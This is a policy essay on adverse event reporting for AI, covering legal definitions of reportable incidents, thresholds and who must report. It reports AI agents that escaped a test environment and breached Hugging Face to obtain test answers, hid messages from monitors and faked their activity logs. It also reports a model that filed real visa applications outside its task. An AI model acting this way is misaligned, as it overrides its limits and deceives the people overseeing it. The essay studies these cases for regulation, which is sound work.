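# Adverse Event Reporting for AI: Mandatory and Voluntary Reports as a Source of Information for Regulators

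## What regulators cannot see, and why reports of harm might help

In adverse event reporting, a public agency collects accounts of harm or near harm from the companies that make a product, the professionals who work with it and the people it affects. The agency looks for patterns and decides whether to warn users, order a recall or ask for new rules. In the United States, the practice developed around medicines. More than 100 people died in 1937 after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which its maker had sold without safety testing. Congress responded the next year with a law requiring evidence of safety before a drug went on sale. Amendments in 1962 required drug companies to report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) recount this history in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* as part of their case for adverse event reporting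 for AI. Aviation, road vehicles and cybersecurity also have reporting systems.

AI has only the beginnings of an adverse event reporting system. Since 2023, China, the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some reports from AI companies. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no US federal law aimed specifically at developers of highly capable AI, and no broad American duty on them to disclose dangerous model behavior to the public.

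Four examples show the range of events that a reporting system for AI might have to handle. A diagnostic device misses a tumor on a scan. A general-purpose chatbot gives a user a wrong diagnosis. A model gives dangerous help with a pathogen, but nobody comes to harm. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, enters an outside company's systems while its developer is testing it. Something similar to the last example happened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

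### Who knows what

A developer, the organization that trains a model or builds a system on one, can see much of what its product does. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, describe the usual layers of monitoring. Automatic filters screen a model's inputs and outputs, slower and more thorough classifiers re-examine the exchanges they flag, and periodic reviews of pooled logs pick up failures the filters missed. Developers also have their internal test results and customer complaints.

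Regulators mostly rely on news stories, lawsuits and whatever companies choose to say. Companies listed on a stock exchange must describe their risks to investors, but Gailmard and colleagues found those filings strategic in tone and short on technical detail, and some firms exaggerate their use of AI. Voluntary disclosure is weakest on the effects of models once they are in use. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, cite a 2024 index of openness in which 14 major developers scored an average of 15% in this area, the lowest of any. Models that a company uses only internally are even harder to monitor. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators have no independent way to find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them.

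The information gap is the difference between what developers and users know about an AI system's failures and what regulators know. The break-ins of 2026 exposed this gap. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of them only from independent researchers, the AI companies, the companies the agents had breached, and government evaluators. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, has urged the government to make sure it learns of new kinds of AI harm through a reporting process rather than from the news.

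Developers also miss some failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Different parties would know about each of the four example events. The hospital may discover the missed tumor months later, when the device's maker still doesn't know that anything went wrong. The chatbot's user may be the only person who connects the bad advice with the illness. The conversation about the pathogen probably exists only in the developer's logs. In the break-in, the developer and the victim would each know only part of what happened.

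### Why testing before release cannot close the gap

Developers test their models before release, often at length, and regulators could in principle demand the results. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues that the results would still leave most of the gap in regulators' knowledge, because the most serious risks of advanced systems often appear only in use.

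One reason is that nobody can list the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. A tester can check a tumor detector against scans with known answers, but a chatbot may get medical questions, legal questions and questions that no tester thought of. Another is that the model that causes harm may no longer be the one the developer tested. Other companies fine-tune models, which means training them further on their own data, and Gailmard and colleagues point to research in which this weakened safety features or degraded performance, sometimes unintentionally. These companies are numerous and varied, so it is hard to supervise each one directly.

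Testing before release can miss rare failures that will occur often in use. Suppose a chatbot makes a certain dangerous error once in a million conversations. A developer who runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing the error. If the released service then handles 100 million conversations a day, the error will occur about 100 times daily. A test with no failures doesn't rule out a much higher rate. After *n* independent trials without a failure, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. For 10,000 trials, that limit is 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 failures a day at the same volume. Testers can improve their chances through red-teaming, in which a friendly team deliberately attacks the system to find a particular weakness, but they have to suspect the weakness first.

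Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, add an argument from normal accident theory, which holds that severe accidents in complex technologies become inevitable over time as the parts of a system interact. The theory describes a tendency and does not give an accident rate, but it suggests that some reporting would be worthwhile even if tests improved a good deal.

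Incidents can also happen during testing. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had been told to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, stresses that Anthropic itself told the government, and that a White House task force then said developers must disclose such incidents immediately. Early proposals for AI reporting concentrated on products already in use, but a reporting system limited to such products would miss both the visa applications and an intrusion by an agent still in testing.

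### The 2023 proposal

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for safety standards, independent audits and a new agency to license advanced AI. Senators from both parties proposed versions of these ideas. That November Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), a group of lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford, published a skeptical reply, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*. They warned that hurried rules tend to fail to prevent the harm they target or to undermine some other goal, and that the government knew too little about AI failures to avoid either mistake. Their first recommendation was adverse event reporting, both mandatory and voluntary.

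The reported events would range from concrete harms, such as misdiagnosis by medical AI, to what they called more abstract concerns, such as the generation of biological pathogens. One agency would manage the system and refer each report to an existing agency with authority over the matter. A missed tumor, for example, would go to the FDA, which already regulates AI medical devices. If no existing agency had authority, the managing agency would identify the gap, so lawmakers would have evidence of it before they tried to fill it.

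Guha, Lawrence and colleagues objected to licensing as a first step largely on practical grounds. A licensing scheme needs a dedicated agency, criteria for who may apply and standards for judging a model before release, and they expected these to take months if not years to establish. The burden would fall hardest on small developers and might leave the market to a few rich companies, some of which were asking for licenses. The longer law review version, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), counted at least eight federal agencies that already had authority over some use of AI. A single super-regulator would have to take over those powers or negotiate around them, and it would know less than the existing agencies about employment, finance or medical devices. It would also compete for scarce staff, since fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs were going into government.

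Legislators had no way to check competing claims about whether chatbots increase biological risk. A student exercise at MIT had led to headlines about chatbots and pandemics. Guha and colleagues compared the chatbots' answers with Wikipedia, found the two substantially similar and judged the added danger unclear. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned Congress of the same danger in 2023, based on internal studies with experts. Gailmard and colleagues observed that the supporting evidence was still not public as of 2025.

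The authors write that reporting would need "relatively few technical and institutional resources". This claim needs testing. It is most plausible when reporting is compared with licensing, and for the work of receiving reports. It is less plausible for reading and investigating them. Bommasani and colleagues also expect limited costs, but they cite an estimate of billions of dollars over ten years for the federal system of mandatory cyber incident reports.

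The idea gathered support quickly. The US National AI Advisory Committee recommended adverse event reporting in the same month as the Stanford brief, according to the committee's document archive (NAIAC, 2025). The California report endorsed the idea in 2025. These endorsements are less independent than they appear, because several people worked on both the Stanford papers and the California report, and some contributors to the California report had also written the committee's recommendation. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written at a Georgetown University research center, added support from outside this group.

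A harder objection is that reports of harm can come too late. Learning from harm suits a product that fails often and mildly, but if the first serious event is a catastrophe, a report of it won't be much use. The system's value therefore depends heavily on whether it also collects reports of events that stop short of harm.

### Hazards, near misses and adverse events

Wei and Heim divide the path to harm into stages. A hazard is a condition in the system itself. For example, the developer of the diagnostic device may have trained it on very few images from one make of scanner. The hazard becomes a "situation" when something exposes it, as when a hospital that owns such a scanner installs the device. If the device then misses a tumor but a radiologist spots it in time, the event is a near miss, because it could have caused harm but did not. If nobody spots the tumor and treatment starts late,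 the result is an adverse event, in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. The pathogen example is a near miss by these definitions, since the dangerous help led to no harm.

The terms for harms and near misses vary, which causes confusion. Some documents use "incident" only for harm, while others also use it for near misses. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses "hazard" for any event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm, including near misses. Laws that require reporting each have their own narrower terms.

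Reports also differ in who sends them and whether they are required. Mandatory reporting is a legal duty on named parties, with a penalty for failing to report. In voluntary reporting, an agency or professional body invites reports from companies, their staff, professionals or researchers but cannot require them. Public reporting, which Dixon and Frase call citizen reporting, is voluntary reporting by users, people harmed, journalists and watchdog groups. All three kinds of report go to an independent outside body, so complaints to a company's help desk and entries in its list of software bugs do not count, although they contain much of what is known about AI failures.

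Reporting differs from auditing and registration. Auditors check whether a system complies with a rule or standard, so they look mainly for problems that someone has already anticipated. Through registration, the government learns which models exist and who is responsible for them, but little about how they behave in use. Guha and colleagues saw a light form of registration as a useful complement to reporting, because when one model fails, a register helps the agency find others that may share the flaw. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that California's law has no such register, so regulators have to work out for themselves which developers it covers.

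Several public databases of AI incidents exist, but their editors build them largely from press coverage. A conversation about a pathogen that was recorded only in the developer's logs would not appear in any of them. Civil society groups have done most of the monitoring of AI after release, but *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) describes their capacity as limited and their access to industry information as restricted.

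### Six things to decide

"Adverse event reporting" names a family of systems, and its members can differ in almost every particular. Gailmard and colleagues identify six things that the designers of any such system must specify:

- **Reportable events:** which events people must report, and which they may.
- **Reportable information and process:** what a report contains, and how the reporter submits it.
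- **Reporting entities:** who has a duty to report, and who has only permission.
- **Timeline:** how soon after an event the report, or each part of it, is due.
- **Information sharing:** who receives the information, and what they may do with it.
- **Penalties and protections:** what happens to those who stay silent, and what shields those who speak up.

The California report's version of this list has only four entries. It leaves out the timeline and the penalties and protections, though the report discusses incentives elsewhere.

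Settling any of the six requires knowing what the reports are for. Wei and Heim distinguish two purposes, learning how to prevent failures and holding someone accountable for them, and found that few systems serve both in practice. A hospital that expects a fine will volunteer less about its near misses. Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants to serve both purposes may need a voluntary system in which companies share what went wrong and a separate channel through which the public can trigger an investigation.

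## Which events should be reported

A reporting threshold is the legal test for whether someone must report an event. The first American and European thresholds for AI depend mainly on harm that has already happened. None of them clearly covers more than one of the four example events. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, commentators disagreed about whether any of these laws required the company to report it.

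### One definition in three states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first law in the country on the safety of frontier models, as the law firm Goodwin noted in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A frontier model, for this purpose, is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Its developer must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The full definition is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law. An event counts if it is one of these:

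- **Tampering or theft:** someone gains unauthorized access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophe:** a "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** the developer or user loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** the model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to provoke it, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

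A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

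These conditions exclude many events. If bad medical advice from one chatbot harmed 60 people, each in a separate conversation, the total would pass 50, but the harms would probably not count as a single incident, and bad advice is not among the listed kinds of conduct. The law also does not define "loss of control."

New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws with incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. An earlier version tied reportable incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage, but Sidhu and colleagues note that the final text adopts California's definition. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Illinois's SB 315 uses the same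 definition. Any weakness in California's wording therefore affects all three laws.

### The European Union's serious incident

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. Serious injury to a single person is enough, and the definition sets no minimum for computing power. It doesn't include near misses, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of its terms undefined or vague.

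The definition supports two reporting duties, and only one has practical effect today. The first concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for these systems, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Even then, the AI Act may not require a report when a medical device misses a tumor, because Article 73, as adopted in 2024, limits AI Act reports about medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights and leaves deaths and injuries to the EU's medical device rules.

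The EU already requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly its counterpart to frontier models) to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these models. The office's enforcement powers began in August 2026 and include demanding documents and obtaining access to models, according to the law firm WSGR.

The severity threshold for this duty is less certain. The Commission has published a reporting template, but Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* describes the criteria for a serious incident with a general-purpose model as still partly unspecified. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance, adds some detail. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that developers who follow the code must track, document and report serious incidents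 throughout a model's life, including before release. The code also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's own definition does not include.

### Definitions that carry no legal duty

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, defines "AI incident" much as the EU does. Its definition covers harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and of certain legal rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Unlike the EU's, it does not require harm to health or property to be serious, and it explicitly includes harm from the development of an AI system as well as from its use. The OECD classifies near misses as "hazards" rather than incidents.

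*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by three US federal agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) in October 2026, takes a different approach. It contains ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the current administration's term for advanced AI.) It defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise either the operator's means of oversight or the limits, explicit or implicit, that the operator set on the task. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so actions an agent takes because of malicious instructions from an outsider do not count.

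This definition does not require harm, or even any effect outside the developer's own systems. The agencies contrast it with the existing federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. An agent that breaks into another company's network causes both kinds of incident, but one that makes an unauthorized payment may cause a control incident without any break-in.

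The agencies also define a "control near-miss" as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This term is narrower than "near miss" in the general sense. For example, an agent that leaves its test environment without doing damage has caused a control incident, even though the event is only a near miss in terms of harm.

### The four examples under each definition

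The table shows which of the four example events fit each definition, assuming that the patient with the missed tumor was harmed by delayed treatment. A "yes" means that the event fits the definition, but not always that someone must report it.

| Event | Critical safety incident (California, New York, Illinois) | Serious incident (EU) | AI incident (OECD) | Control incident (US federal practices) |
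|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnostic device misses a tumor | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A general chatbot gives a wrong diagnosis | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| A model gives dangerous help with a pathogen, but nobody is harmed | No | No | No, but a hazard | No |
| An agent under test enters an outside company's systems | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |

The state definition does not cover the missed tumor. A tumor detector is unlikely to need anywhere near the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, and even for a device built on a frontier model, a single injury counts only if it results from tampering, theft or loss of control. The EU and OECD definitions both cover the event, because late treatment can seriously harm health and both include indirect causes, such as a radiologist relying on the device. The federal practices do not cover it, because the device did the task its operator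 gave it, but did it badly.

The chatbot may well run on a frontier model, but a wrong answer is not one of the four kinds of critical safety incident, even if the user dies. In the EU, there is no serious incident if the user recovers without serious harm. If the user is seriously harmed, the words "directly or indirectly" seem to cover the case, but someone would have to show that the advice made the illness worse. A general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, so any duty to report would come from the rules for general-purpose models, whose criteria are unfinished. Under the OECD definitions, the case is an incident if the user's health was harmed at all and a hazard if it wasn't, but the example doesn't specify which. No control incident has occurred, because the chatbot was answering the question it had received.

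The conversation about the pathogen does not meet any of the tests in the table. SB 53 lists expert-level help with a biological weapon among its catastrophic risks, yet a developer that finds such help in its logs does not have to report it until a disaster follows. The deception category does not apply, because a model that answers a dangerous question is not deceiving its developer. The EU definition also requires a harmful result. Under the federal practices, the user who asked for the help would probably count as an adversarial source, so the model's action was not uninstructed. Only the OECD's separate category of hazards could include the event, and nobody has a legal duty to report to the OECD. The 2023 Stanford proposal, however, singled out the generation of biological pathogens as something to report.

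The agent's entry into an outside company's systems is plainly a control incident. It also fits the OECD definition on an ordinary reading, since the definition covers development and the victim's compromised systems count as harmed property. The two doubtful results have already been tested in practice.

### The breach of Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards and confined the models to a test environment without internet access. Agents built on two models, one of them unreleased, left that environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena describe the breach as the first known autonomous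 cyber incident carried out by systems not yet available to the public.

The breach caused limited financial loss and no physical injury, so only the deception part of the state definition could apply. Arnold and Llerena, writing within weeks of the breach, examined each of that part's conditions separately.

One requirement was that the agents had deceived OpenAI. This was unclear in July because public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Better evidence came in late August from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two research groups to which OpenAI had given limited access. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs comes close to the plain meaning of deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring.

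The deception also had to occur outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. This exception is narrower than the one in Mission Local's summary, which says the law covers only incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena could tell, the company did not design it to provoke an attack on a real business, so the exception probably doesn't apply.

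The last condition, that the event demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that nearly every improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible consequences of its actions, and that a breach with small losses falls far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. However, the law's list of catastrophic conduct includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which this was. The condition concerns how much the event reveals about a future disaster, and reasonable people will estimate that differently.

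At a California legislative hearing on August 10, about two weeks before the METR report, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. With a threshold this high, the state cannot easily tell whether a lack of reports means that nothing reportable has happened or that companies are failing to report.

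Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that a developer has to know whether its model was deceptive, and what the event implies about the risk of catastrophe, before it knows whether it must report. But a report and an investigation are supposed to answer those questions.

After the breach, OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of SB 1047, a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach.

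OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that similar events in future may not be. Hennis (2026), writing for a company that sells training in AI compliance, takes a more skeptical view in the title *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. The Act's wording allows both views, because it is unclear whether Hugging Face's losses amount to "serious harm to property" and whether a platform for sharing AI models is critical infrastructure. One of the models was also unreleased, and lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to unreleased models. The Code of Practice supports reporting, because it covers a model's whole life and mentions cyberattacks, but it is voluntary and cannot widen the Act's definition.

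A second case suggests how much the decision to report rests with the company. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not formally reported another security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which broke the story, adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it must be reported. By mid-October the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' intrusions into other firms, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The outcome may settle some of these questions, though lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these events at all, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

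### Twenty visa applications

The visa applications that Anthropic's model filed during testing did almost no damage, and the State Department said its systems were never compromised. The state laws did not require a report, because nobody was hurt and the public account contains no sign that the model deceived Anthropic. The incident does not fit the EU definition either.

The federal definition probably covers this episode. Hoefer argues that it looks very much like a control incident, because nobody hacked or tricked the model, and it moved from a practice environment into a real government process outside its task. The only uncertain term in the definition is "significant", since people could disagree about whether 20 incomplete forms qualify.

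Developers and regulators can learn more from this case than its consequences suggest. The applications came months apart, so the conditions that produced the error persisted. The trigger was a page that failed to load, which could easily happen to other developers who test agents on copies of real websites. If the task had been to practice a bank transfer, the same failure might have moved real money. The remedy is also fairly clear. The federal practices advise developers to restrict an agent's network access to an approved list of sites where possible, which would have kept the model away from the real form.

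Anthropic disclosed another episode, in which a model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. That too would fall below the state thresholds, although an outside agency had to deal with it. A regulator that saw both reports might suspect a common weakness in how developers separate tests from the outside world.

### How much to collect

The dispute over how broad reporting should be starts with how many reports the agency can read. Gailmard and colleagues favor starting with a narrow set of reportable events, so that important reports are not lost among trivial ones. Recent figures give this argument some support. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating that many incidents in September 2026. A state emergency office that received all of them would struggle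 to find the next Hugging Face breach.

The number of reports an agency can handle depends on what it does with each one. Suppose developers sent 20,000 reports a year. Reading each one for 15 minutes would take 5,000 hours, which is work for about three full-time staff. If each report led to a week's investigation, the agency would need more than 400. An agency can therefore accept many more reports than it can investigate, provided it can sort them reliably.

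Companies can also tell more easily when a narrow duty applies. The term "near miss" can be read broadly or narrowly. If a filter stops an agent from opening a forbidden website, the event may have carried a "reasonably foreseeable" risk of a control incident. A large developer's filters might stop thousands of such attempts a day. A cautious legal department could report all of them and a less cautious one could report none, so the regulator's figures would reflect how cautious the lawyers are more than how safe the models are.

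GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Its best evidence comes from 2026. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, and one of the models involved was not yet available to the public, so a reporting duty triggered only by release or injury would not have covered it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) explains that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, which has advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

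California's law already covers internal use, and its reporting form must include a question about whether a frontier model was in internal use at the time of the incident. But an incident qualifies only if it involves injury, catastrophe or a particular kind of deception, so adding more language about internal use would accomplish very little unless those criteria also changed.

Near misses also happen sooner than disasters. If one unauthorized intrusion in 100 causes serious harm, an average of 99 harmless ones will precede the first serious case. A regulator that receives only reports of serious harm learns nothing from those 99. This argument for reporting near misses holds only if harmless and harmful intrusions share causes, which nobody has yet established for AI agents. Hoefer responds that the reports would supply the evidence by showing which alarming events recur and which rarely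 lead to harm. Supporters of a narrow start can reply that this is a good case for research, and that a voluntary channel could collect enough near misses for it. That reply depends on whether companies would volunteer them. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although such systems are routine in other high-risk industries.

Others would go further and collect events of every type, from every kind of model. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto research in which publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapted as it spread. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations could leave out many such models. SB 53 only encourages reports about models below the threshold, even though, according to its preamble, they may pose catastrophic risks in future. The broader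 argument for collecting everything is that reporting exists to catch failures nobody predicted, which drafters can't put on a list of reportable events.

The practical objection to collecting a wider range of events is that the reports would have less in common. An office that knows frontier models has no particular skill in judging a missed tumor or an unfair hiring decision. Supporters can answer that the referrals in the 2023 Stanford proposal would solve this problem. Deciding how to count incidents is harder. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether the same failure, repeated many times, is one incident or many. A chatbot flaw that gives 100 people the same wrong diagnosis could produce 100 reports or one, and a reporting duty that covers everyday errors would need a counting rule from the start.

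Part of the disagreement comes from confusing a narrow duty with a high threshold. SB 53 is narrow because it requires severe harm or a judgment about catastrophe. A law could be just as narrow without either requirement if it listed a few events that a developer can recognize from its own records: an agent enters an outside system without permission, someone steals a model's weights, a model disables or falsifies its monitoring, or a model gives weapons help that the developer's own tests class as dangerous. Arnold and Llerena support part of this approach. They would make model theft and loss of control reportable even without harm, keep the basic report short so that the law can cover more events, and reserve heavier disclosure for a smaller group. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill before Congress that would similarly require reports of dangerous behavior, such as attempts to evade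 human oversight.

A list like this would cover the Hugging Face breach and the pathogen conversation without bringing in large numbers of blocked website visits. It would cover the visa applications only if "enters an outside system" included public websites, and that wording would need care because agents constantly visit public websites in their ordinary work. It would leave out the chatbot's wrong diagnosis. Such errors are common, hard to verify and often invisible to the developer, and voluntary and public reporting are better suited to collecting them.

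Developers and regulators would also have to revise the list as they learned which events matter. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect serious incidents to become more frequent as models improve, and they want California to make sure that the government receives enough information about these incidents. California's SB 53 requires a yearly review of the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so changing that definition will probably take a new statute. New York may be able to adjust more easily, because its law gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office could at least clarify what deception and increased catastrophic risk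 mean before the first contested case.

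## Who must report and who may

A duty to report works only if it falls on someone who can find out that the event happened. In three of the four example events, the first person to notice would probably work outside the company that built the AI system.

### Who would know first

The first person to suspect a missed tumor is likely to be a doctor who sees the patient later, when the tumor appears on a new scan or causes symptoms. The hospital can confirm the failure because it has the old scan and the device's output. The manufacturer learns of it only if someone tells the company. American rules for medical devices already reflect this. Gailmard and colleagues explain that manufacturers, importers and the facilities that use devices must report to the FDA, while doctors, patients and consumers may do so voluntarily.

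When a chatbot gives a wrong diagnosis, the developer has the conversation but doesn't know what happened to the user afterwards. The user, or a doctor who treats the user later, knows the outcome but can't tell whether other people received the same advice. A law could hardly punish sick people for not filing a report, and a developer can't report an injury it doesn't know about. A workable law would require the developer to report serious cases once it receives complaints about them.

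Consumers tend to complain to companies. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers with product problems told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. A regulator that relied on its own complaints website would miss most of what users report. China already requires AI companies to give users a way to report problems. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also commit to giving users, third parties and companies that build on their models a clear way to do so.

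Only the developer can find the conversation about the pathogen. The user who wanted the help won't report it, and there is no victim to complain. An outside tester who got similar help from the model could report the weakness, but not the conversation. Without a duty on the developer, a regulator would learn of the conversation only if the company or one of its employees chose to come forward.

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack on its systems and told law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A victim can describe the damage, but the developer has the records that explain why its agents left the test. Any organization with a computer network could be a victim, so it makes more sense to require developers to report and let victims report voluntarily.

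| Event | Likely first to know | Who should have a duty | Who needs an open channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnostic device misses a tumor | A doctor who sees the patient later | The maker and the hospital | Doctors and patients |
| A general chatbot gives a wrong diagnosis | The user or a treating doctor | The developer, once it receives a serious complaint | Users, families and doctors |
| A model gives dangerous help with a pathogen, but nobody is harmed | The developer | The developer | The developer's staff and outside testers |
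| An agent under test enters an outside company's systems | The victim or the developer | The developer | Victims and security researchers |

Under this arrangement an agency would sometimes receive two reports of one event, which is useful because the second may add detail. Wei and Heim describe a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which air traffic employees supplied 7% of the reports in the federal database and added information to another 7% that had come from other sources. If a victim reports an intrusion and the developer doesn't, the agency also has a reason to call the developer.

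### Why companies and professionals stay silent

Suppose a developer discovers that its agents can escape from a widely used type of test environment. It fixes its own copy, so reporting the flaw would not make it any safer. Reporting would also cost it $2 million in legal work, lost sales and embarrassment. Five rivals use the same environment, and each would avoid $1 million in losses by learning of the flaw. A report would leave the six companies $3 million better off in total, but the developer would bear the whole cost, so it stays silent. A legal duty to report changes this only if the expected penalty exceeds the cost of reporting. If the regulator has a one in ten chance of discovering the omission, the fine must be more than $20 million.

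Developers share some safety information voluntarily. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* credits the first year of exchanges with concrete safety improvements but gives no examples. It also warns that sharing quickly becomes less valuable when participants fear penalties, lawsuits or losing a competitive advantage. The agreement helps rivals learn from one another, but regulators are not yet part of it.

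Medicine offers the best evidence of how much goes unreported. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries, comparing the drug reactions that researchers found through intensive data collection with those that were reported to an official system. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Doctors often failed to report even serious reactions. In five studies of general practice, the median was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, while in five hospital studies it was 95% for serious reactions.

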